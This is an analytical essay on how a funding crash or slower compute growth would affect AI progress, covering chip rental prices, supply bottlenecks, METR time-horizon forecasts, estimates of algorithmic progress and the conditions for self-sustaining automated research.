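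### Cheap compute after a crash

Chips can still be used after their owner goes bankrupt. Renting them out makes more sense than switching them off as long as the rent is higher than the cost of running them. If that cost is 40% of the old rent (a guess), rents could fall by up to 60% before owners had reason to switch the chips off. A long bankruptcy case might leave some of them idle for months.

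Rental prices for AI chips have already fallen once in this boom. According to Epoch AI, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and just over $2 in 2024. CNAS found in May that the price had risen above where it was several years earlier.

How much a developer gains from a fall in compute rents depends on its existing contracts. If rents fell by 30%, a developer with a fixed budget and no contracts could rent 43% more compute. A developer with 80% of its budget committed to contracts at the old price could rent only 9% more. A new competitor with cash would benefit immediately, but OpenAI would benefit slowly because it mostly rents on long contracts.

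A developer might also be unable to pay for the computing power it has ordered. Anthropic and OpenAI both run this risk, given the size of their commitments. Patel puts the rent for a gigawatt at $10–13 billion a year. A developer that has contracted for 5 gigawatts at $12 billion each owes $60 billion a year. If it can raise only $45 billion, it has to give up a quarter of the capacity or persuade the owners to accept $9 billion a gigawatt. Many owners would accept the lower rent in a crash, because they would struggle to find another tenant at the old price. An owner with heavy debts might be unable to accept less, and would then lose the data centre to its lenders.

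Hyperscalers are the likely buyers of failed neoclouds' compute. The five largest owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, and a wave of neocloud failures would raise that share. Google would be in the strongest position because it owns about a quarter of the world total. It rents out or sells about half of its AI compute through its cloud business, and could move some of that to its own researchers as contracts ended.

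Buying a single data centre could change the ranking of the leading developers. The largest known one, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, nearly as much as OpenAI had in total a year ago. So a crash could slow the growth of the world's computing power and still leave one developer with more than it would otherwise have had.

### When money isn't the limit

When factories have sold everything they can make, a small cut in funding mostly lowers prices. Suppose chipmakers can produce 100 units and buyers want 130 at the current price. If budgets shrink and buyers want only 110, the factories still sell all 100. Buyers pay less for each unit, and the world gets the same amount of compute.

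Lower prices could offset part of a cut in spending. TrendForce estimates that higher component prices added about $25 billion to Microsoft's $190 billion capex outlook. If those prices returned to their earlier level, Microsoft could spend 13% less and buy the same equipment. Nvidia could also accept lower profit margins, which are now high, to keep sales going. But lower prices would fall far short of making up for a 50% cut.

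Chips were the tightest constraint this spring, according to CNAS, whereas electricity was most often the tightest in 2024 and 2025. The table gives CNAS's findings from May, except for the electricity forecast, which comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

| Input | State in 2026 | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of them, had run its key production lines at or above full capacity since late 2025 | TSMC expected supply to meet demand in 2027; new factories take two to four years |
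| Memory | Some prices had risen more than 600% in 2025 | The manufacturer SK Hynix said the shortage could last until 2030 |
| Packaging, which joins processors and memory | Tight but easing | Capacity has grown considerably since 2023 |
| Electricity | Still the main limit for some companies | US AI data centres will need 20–30 gigawatts by late 2027; 30 would be about 5% of average US generation |

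Until recently, AI companies could get more of these inputs by outbidding other industries. That no longer works for packaging or high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because four AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025. Smartphone makers still use many advanced processors, but AI companies have begun to reach the limits of TSMC's total capacity to make those too.

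Microsoft was still short of capacity in October, but supply is growing. Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's AI chips in the third quarter, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new compute has slowed from its 2.5-fold rate, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

It is also hard to predict which input will be scarcest. In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted that memory and packaging would hold AI back over the next three years and that processor production was very unlikely to. The forecast was right about memory, but processors became one of the worst bottlenecks within about a year.

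Orders may exaggerate the shortage. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could make. If every order were real, TSMC's factories would stay full even if customers cancelled half of them. But during the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, customers ordered twice to be sure of getting enough, and manufacturers that expanded in response ended up with idle factories and large losses.

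A modest funding cut in early 2027 would reduce compute only slightly at first. The same cut in 2028 would probably reduce it more, because TSMC's supply should have caught up with demand by then and fewer buyers would be waiting to take over cancelled orders, though memory might still be scarce.

Lower prices would reduce the supply of computing power later, by discouraging chipmakers from building factories. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and the memory makers were losing money at the time. Those cuts are a large part of why chips are scarce now. If a slump in 2028 had the same effect, a shortage of factories would limit computing power from about 2030, by which time funding might have recovered.

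## How slower compute growth becomes slower progress

If computing power grows more slowly, AI models will probably improve more slowly too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates by how much. In its theory, halving the growth rate of research compute (the compute a developer uses for training and experiments) also halves the growth rate of AI capability. Using OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, the paper forecasts that AI would manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

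### What a time horizon measures

The paper measures capability by the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The method has three steps, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

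1. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do tasks from their own fields, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates.
2. An AI model tries each of the tasks, of which there are over a hundred, six times.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter.

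The three hours in a three-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The model's chance of success on a particular three-hour task can be well above or below even. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to February. The last row of the table comes from METR's November update, as described in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

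| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The recent figures are much less certain than the early ones. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had few tasks left to find where it would fail. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks.

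METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase each year. Whitfill and colleagues built their theory on that trend.

### From compute to capability

According to the theory, a developer can get a better model by using more training compute or better training methods, and it finds better methods by running experiments, which also use compute.

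| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | The 50% time horizon, in minutes |
| C | Training compute, in arithmetic operations |
| E | Experimental compute, in arithmetic operations |
| A | Algorithmic efficiency: how many times further a unit of training compute goes than it once did |
| γ | How strongly the horizon responds to A × C |
| λ | How strongly algorithmic progress responds to E |
| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises |

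The first equation is *Y = F(A × C)*, where F is some smooth function. If a new method can train an equally good model with a third of the compute, A has tripled, which has the same effect on Y as tripling C.

The second equation comes from the economics of innovation:

*growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β*

More experiments speed up algorithmic progress, while past progress slows it down because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

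Growth rates here are logarithmic. Compute that quadruples every year has twice the growth rate of compute that doubles every year, because two doublings make a quadrupling. The main result then follows in four steps:

1. A and C multiply each other, so their growth rates add up: *growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)*.
2. If E grows steadily, the growth of A settles at the rate where extra experiments just make up for the rising difficulty. E^λ then grows as fast as A^β, so *growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E*.
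3. If C and E both grow as fast as total research compute, then *growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute*.
4. The horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this theory, that is possible only if γ stayed the same. The multiplier in step 3 is then constant, and halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and use a separate estimate for OpenAI of 0.95 for λ ÷ β. The multiplier is then 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89. If research compute quadruples every year, the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year and doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. If research compute only doubles every year, the horizon doubles about every 14 months.

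The third step assumes that developers keep the same balance between training and experiments. A developer short of compute could move some from experiments to training, but wouldn't gain much. The paper assumes that training uses about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. Doubling that share would cut experiments by 11% and lengthen the horizon by about 30%, or less than three months of progress at the old trend.

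The theory also treats compute as the only input to algorithmic research. Adding human researchers changes the result little (halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%). But treating compute as the only input rules out runaway progress, in which AI systems doing the research keep improving algorithms without more compute.

A compute slowdown would take time to affect new models, because algorithmic progress would adjust over several months and developers would still be training and releasing models they had planned earlier.

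### Testing the theory on two model families

Steady growth in both compute and capability can't show that one caused the other. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and so did many other things in the industry. If capability had depended mostly on staff or training data, a chart of compute and capability would still show two straight lines.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same training methods, so A is constant and only C changes. If the theory is right, each doubling of training compute should multiply the horizon by the same factor, and this factor should be similar in both families.

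They mostly estimated the models' horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. This gave 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation (R-squared of 0.906).

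The larger models did slightly worse than a straight line would predict. One reason may be that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating how much compute a well-balanced training run would have needed for the same result. This raised the R-squared to 0.949, but the trend still levelled off somewhat at the top.

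The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but two model families from 2024 are a small sample. Neither is a family of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have driven much of the progress since then.

The test also covers only the first equation. Training methods hardly change within a family, so the test provides no evidence on whether more experimental compute leads to better algorithms. The claim that progress halves depends on that effect. The paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 37). If efficiency kept growing at that rate regardless of compute, halving the growth of training compute would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter. The actual slowdown is probably between a quarter and a half, unless returns to compute are diminishing.

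### The forecast from OpenAI's 2025 plans

To put dates on the theory's predictions, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025. They extended the estimates to 2030 using OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. In this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its usual pace until 2028 and then slows. After 2030, it keeps growing at the rate projected for 2029–30.

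| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If progress runs at half speed from the start of 2028, a milestone due in the middle of 2028 arrives half a year late, one due at the start of 2030 arrives two years late, and one due at the start of 2033 arrives five years late. Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as choosing longer tasks, since a model reaches 80% reliability on month-long tasks well after it reaches 50%.

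The published delays imply a steeper slowdown than the one in this example. If month-long tasks were due one or two years after compute growth slowed and arrived four years late, progress must have slowed to between a fifth and a third of its earlier rate. A forecaster who expects spending to grow more slowly but not stop should therefore expect shorter delays than the paper's.

Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allow the effect of extra compute to weaken as models grow, the fit to the Llama and Qwen data improves slightly, to an R-squared of 0.972, and the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to a slight curve in a line fitted to 30 points, so the exact delays are not very reliable.

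OpenAI's plans have also grown since 2025. The Information's headline put the company's computing costs at $350 billion, but by late 2026 OpenAI had committed to buying about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. If it can pay for all of it, compute growth will slow later than the paper assumed and the delays will be shorter. If investors stop funding OpenAI in 2028, the slowdown could come about when the paper projected, though from a higher level of compute.

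Compute growth could also slow while funders are still willing to pay, because larger investments take longer to turn into working compute. Epoch AI makes this argument in an analysis that the paper cites.

(Whitfill and colleagues have also released a web tool that converts any path of compute or spending into a path for METR's time horizon.)

### Whether compute growth explains the recent speed-up

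Since 2024, time horizons have doubled much faster than the seven-month trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Poleg's chart cites METR's estimate of about 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's data, gives about three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025. Faisal reports that METR's November update found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which means that horizons grow about tenfold a year.

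Progress has been faster than even people close to the data expected. In January, a METR researcher predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, she thought that forecast was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

The speed-up probably doesn't come from how time horizons are measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, an error that large in the horizons would shift the date of a milestone by only about four months.

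The same proportional increase in the time horizon is harder to achieve from some starting points than from others, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the fast growth up to 2024, when the best models' horizons passed 30 minutes, but not why growth was even faster in 2025.

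The speed-up is a better test of the theory than the steady years before it. OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. If that relationship still held, research compute would now have to be growing about tenfold a year as well.

Research compute has probably grown more slowly than the theory requires. Compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, and each dollar buys 45% more compute every year. Their total compute therefore grows by factors of 4.4 and 5.8 a year, or less if this year's higher rental prices affect them. In logarithmic terms, that is roughly two thirds and three quarters of the required rate. Research compute can't outgrow the total for long, because it already made up about 60% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. In the theory, growth at these rates would double the horizon every five to six months, but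 the horizon is actually doubling in less than four months.

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November after its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, supports the same conclusion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a combined index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall estimate of the speed-up, which is less precise, at 1.3 to 3 times.

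Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public report because it considered the data proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The quoted finding covers only training compute, but the theory also depends on experiments.

In the November essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano disagree with METR about the cause of the speed-up. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. If they are right, the theory fits the evidence better than the comparison above suggests, and a funding cut would slow progress more.

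Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, may explain part of the gap. It works best where software can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers train these models largely with reinforcement learning.

Data that OpenAI published this autumn fit this explanation. They show how well its models predict text after basic training alone. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, though almost three years newer. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. The results of basic training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

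Reinforcement learning started with a small share of training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. Progress would then slow even if funding kept growing, so anyone tracking time horizons during a spending plateau could attribute too much of the slowdown to the plateau.

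The faster pace also makes some of the paper's forecasts out of date. One was that a compute slowdown would delay AI's ability to do week-long tasks by two years, but GPT-6 Astra can already do them about half the time. A working month is about four times as long as a working week, so month-long tasks are two doublings away. AI would reach them in spring 2027 at the current pace, or by the end of that year at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. A plateau in 2028 would come too late to delay that milestone, but it could still delay AI's ability to do the same tasks with 80% reliability.

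### How much of real work the measure covers

A model with a one-week horizon can do fewer than half of the week-long jobs in an ordinary company. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample. All the original tasks have answers that software can check, and none require working with others. METR acknowledges these differences from ordinary work.

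Figures from inside AI companies show how large the gap is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents complete its own research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded on close to 50% of tasks of two to four hours, while METR's 50% horizon was about a work week, more than ten times longer. The gap is wider at 80% reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark scores would suggest.

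But OpenAI's figures also show fast progress. In each month, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 10 or 11 percentage points. Between March and October, success rates rose by 22 or 23 points, equivalent to about two doublings of task length in seven months, which is close to METR's pace. According to the same essay, from June to October OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart, so agents may be improving on long tasks faster than they become reliable on short ones.

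If real work stays ten times harder than METR's tasks, AI will reach each milestone in real work a little over three doublings later than on those tasks, or about a year at the current pace. If compute growth halved before then, the delay would be two years. A spending plateau in 2028 would therefore affect the economic use of AI more than METR's results, because AI may already have reached many of the same milestones on METR's tasks by then.

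The estimate of γ comes mainly from benchmarks with clear right answers, so it may not apply to tasks that require judgement. In METR's November tests, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If extra compute does little to improve judgement, a compute slowdown would do little to delay progress on these tasks, which would depend more on whether researchers find better ways to train judgement.

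## Whether better algorithms and automated research would make up for less compute

The forecast that AI's ability to do month-long tasks would be delayed from 2029 to 2033 assumes that better training methods come only from experiments, an assumption Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. Researchers also make progress by thinking harder about which experiments to run, and AI models now do part of their work. If methods kept improving while compute stood still, a funding plateau would slow AI progress much less than forecast.

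How much AI progress would slow with less compute depends on how fast algorithms improve. Training compute has grown roughly fourfold a year. If it stopped growing but better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency) would grow threefold a year instead of twelvefold. Measured on a logarithmic scale, progress would continue at 44% of its old speed.

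### How fast methods improve

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, collects most of the estimates in the table. They include two by Ho and co-authors and one by Scher. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The last column applies the calculation above to each estimate.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Stated range | Speed kept if compute stops growing |
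|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 44% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5× | 2–37× | 47% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2–50× | 56% |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× | 62% |
| Scher, 2025 | 16× | – | 67% |
| MIRI | 60× | – | 75% |

Other estimates fall near the bottom of this range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of 3–4 times a year, including a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

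The estimates differ partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. Researchers commonly fit a trend line to the models that reached a given capability with the least compute, but there are often only a few such models, so a single pair can skew the result. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that is a fivefold gain in a month, which would compound to about 240-million-fold in a year.

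This method also measures how quickly other developers catch up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. A developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the original BERT model with 3% of its training compute. Developers can't use this shortcut to reach a level no model has reached before, so the 60-fold figure is weak evidence of the pace at the frontier.

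Statistical models, by contrast, rely on overly strong assumptions. Ho's 2024 estimate treats all developers as having equally good methods at any one time, and correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. On the other hand, most of the estimates largely miss improvements in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Three to six times a year is a reasonable working range for frontier models, but the true rate could easily lie outside it.

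### How much of the progress needed growing compute

Even the lowest figure may overstate what better methods can do without more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with and without certain innovations to measure how much each one helped. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, all the innovations they tested made a small model only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, an older design.

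The gain was larger for bigger models. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, the design behind today's language models. To reach a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012:

- 352 times from switching from LSTMs to transformers
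- 3.7 times from a better balance between model size and training data
- 2.6 times from everything else

The first two account for 88% of the progress, counting every doubling equally, and both save more compute as models get larger. A developer who adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips would therefore have appeared to make algorithmic progress every year.

That apparent progress would stop in a plateau. After the transformer, the other changes multiplied efficiency by about 9.6 (3.7 × 2.6) at the scale of 2023, or about 1.5 times a year over six years. If methods improved only that fast and compute stayed flat, AI would progress at less than a fifth of its old speed, compared with 44% in the first example.

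This figure is probably too pessimistic. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute, stopped at 2023, before reinforcement learning became important, and ran no experiments on training data. Epoch AI's essay argues that better data may explain most of the recent gains, since models improved in 2025 although training compute hardly grew. Still, compute probably contributed more to progress than the standard estimates suggest. Even by those estimates, it contributed more than better methods did over the previous decade, as Ho found in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

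Compute also helps researchers recognise a good method. Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale. Ideas can also fail at small scale but work at large scale, and a developer that can't afford large tests would never discover that they work.

### Adding researchers to the model

An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues adds human researchers to their equations. With the same 0.95 as before for the effect of research growth on algorithmic growth, the formula becomes:

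*growth of time horizon = γ × [(1 + 0.95 × (1 − α)) × growth of research compute + 0.95 × α × growth of research labour]*

Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, and α is the weight of labour in research, from 0 to 1. When α = 0, only compute matters, as in the original theory. A separate estimate for OpenAI puts α at about 0.67.

Suppose research compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, and a milestone would otherwise have been two years away. OpenAI's staff has grown by a factor of 1.6 a year. The natural logs of these growth factors are 1.39 for quadrupling, 0.69 for doubling and 0.47 for staff. The expression in square brackets falls from 2.12 to 1.21, so progress slows by 43% and the milestone arrives 18 months late. The table gives the delay for other values.

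| Weight of labour (α) | Growth in research labour per year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 24 months |
| 0.33 | 1.6× | 21 months |
| 0.67 | 1.6× | 18 months |
| 0.67 | 2.5× | 15 months |
| 0.67 | 4× | 12 months |
| 0.67 | 10× | 9 months |
| 0.90 | 4× | 9 months |

Hiring people can't sustain the growth in research labour shown in the last three rows, but AI might. If AI made research labour grow 4-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold, the delay would shrink by a third.

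The table assumes that research labour would grow as fast after the slowdown as without it. But AI systems that do research need chips, so slower growth in compute could also slow the growth of research labour. If halving the growth of compute also halved the growth of labour, the delay would return to 24 months whatever the value of α. Better models and more efficient ways of running them could prevent this, but slower growth in compute would still remove part of any gain from AI labour.

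### Whether labour can replace compute

The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for some missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to test this by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily developers replace one input with another when relative prices change. They used data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful labour can compensate for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually holds back progress however many researchers there are.

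Estimates of how easily research labor can replace compute depend on how compute is measured. When research compute was counted directly, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which implies that labor can readily replace compute. When compute was measured by how many experiments it could run near the size of the largest AI models, the elasticity was about zero, which implies that labor can hardly replace it at all.

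Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and developers bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that a single full-size experiment became more expensive relative to salaries. Developers still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they had no good substitute for it.

The data aren't good enough to show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. A later estimate is that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the error could badly distort the second result.

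In the second model, progress could continue during a plateau. If the largest AI models stop growing, the same research compute is enough to run the same number of full-size experiments each year. Human researchers could keep finding better methods from those experiments, but adding millions of AI researchers wouldn't speed up that work much.

### When AI research could sustain itself

In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI models improve faster and faster without more chips or people. That would break the link between funding and progress, at least for a while. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for it:

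*return to research × research effort gained from better models × capability gained from better methods > 1*

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores. They estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. On past trends, raising a model's score by one ECI point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if a model that is one point better makes research at least 15% more productive.

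The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic staff have since estimated in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, but that it appears to be getting stronger.

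This conclusion depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain is only about 4% a point, below both thresholds.

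Below the threshold, AI research magnifies the effect of compute but doesn't replace compute. At 9% a point, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to better models, which produce a further gain of 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. A cut in compute growth would compound in the same way, because weaker models would be less useful for research.

An acceleration could also begin and then stall. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Training becomes about twice as efficient, but the other step then limits further progress. METR saw something similar in July when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while human contributors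 could still achieve a 1% speed-up for about $2,500 of labour.

Even millions of automated researchers would have to divide up their work and combine the results. In a July report included in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that this could limit progress even after AI has automated all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model of when AI can replace human researchers, but it leaves shortages of training and experimental compute to future work, so it doesn't overturn the September result.

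### What developers' own figures show

Developers report rapid growth in automated research, though most of their figures measure activity. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April, an Anthropic model made better research decisions than the company's researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less.

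Outside evidence supports the same conclusion but is less dramatic. Epoch AI found that people working on OpenAI's Codex software merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. *Our latest work* reports that in November Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

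METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before is the best evidence that automation speeds up progress as well as research activity. If the speed-up lasted, it would roughly offset a slowdown in compute growth that halved the pace of progress. But in these models of AI progress, a single jump in research productivity speeds up progress only temporarily, because improvements get harder to find. The faster pace would last only if AI kept making researchers more productive.

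In a 2025 METR study, the median chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among experienced forecasters. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because such an AI could exist without causing an acceleration.

### How a funding cut would change the research

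Developers short of money would buy fewer chips and hire fewer researchers. The earlier example with α at 0.67 assumed that staff numbers kept growing, and the milestone was 18 months late. If the developer stopped hiring, it would be 32 months late. This delay is longer than in the compute-only theory because compute grows more slowly and staff numbers stop growing altogether.

Spending on data would fall too. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. If better data has been the main source of progress, cutting this spending could slow progress as much as cutting compute, though AI models may learn to build some of the environments themselves.

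Research would also have to compete with paying customers for chips. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes recent gains partly to letting models use more compute before they answer. This improves results without a larger training run, but makes every difficult question more expensive to answer.

According to the report, AI progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate research. The report cites shortages of data and energy as examples of what could slow progress, and these can occur even when funding is plentiful.

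A shortage of compute could also push developers to look for methods that get more out of each training run, as university laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past innovations may have worked best at large scale because developers expected to keep scaling. Serving customers with less compute would help as well. If a developer used 40% of its compute for customers and the rest for research, halving the compute needed for each answer would let it move 20% to research. That would raise research compute by a third, provided that customers didn't increase their usage.

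DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with far fewer advanced chips than its American rivals, is the usual example of a company using compute more efficiently because it has less of it. Within months, it came close to matching OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, with less training compute. Ordinary progress in methods would explain this if they improve as fast as the estimates suggest, since six months of progress at three to ten times a year would cut the compute required by about 40–70%. According to Epoch AI's essay, DeepSeek may also have relied heavily on distillation.

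DeepSeek's success shows that a developer with little compute can stay close behind one with more. It is weaker evidence that scarcity speeds up progress at the frontier, since the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index in November were both American. Chinese developers still have much less compute than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If investment levelled off worldwide, the leading developers would have to find ways to use less compute without a stronger model to copy.

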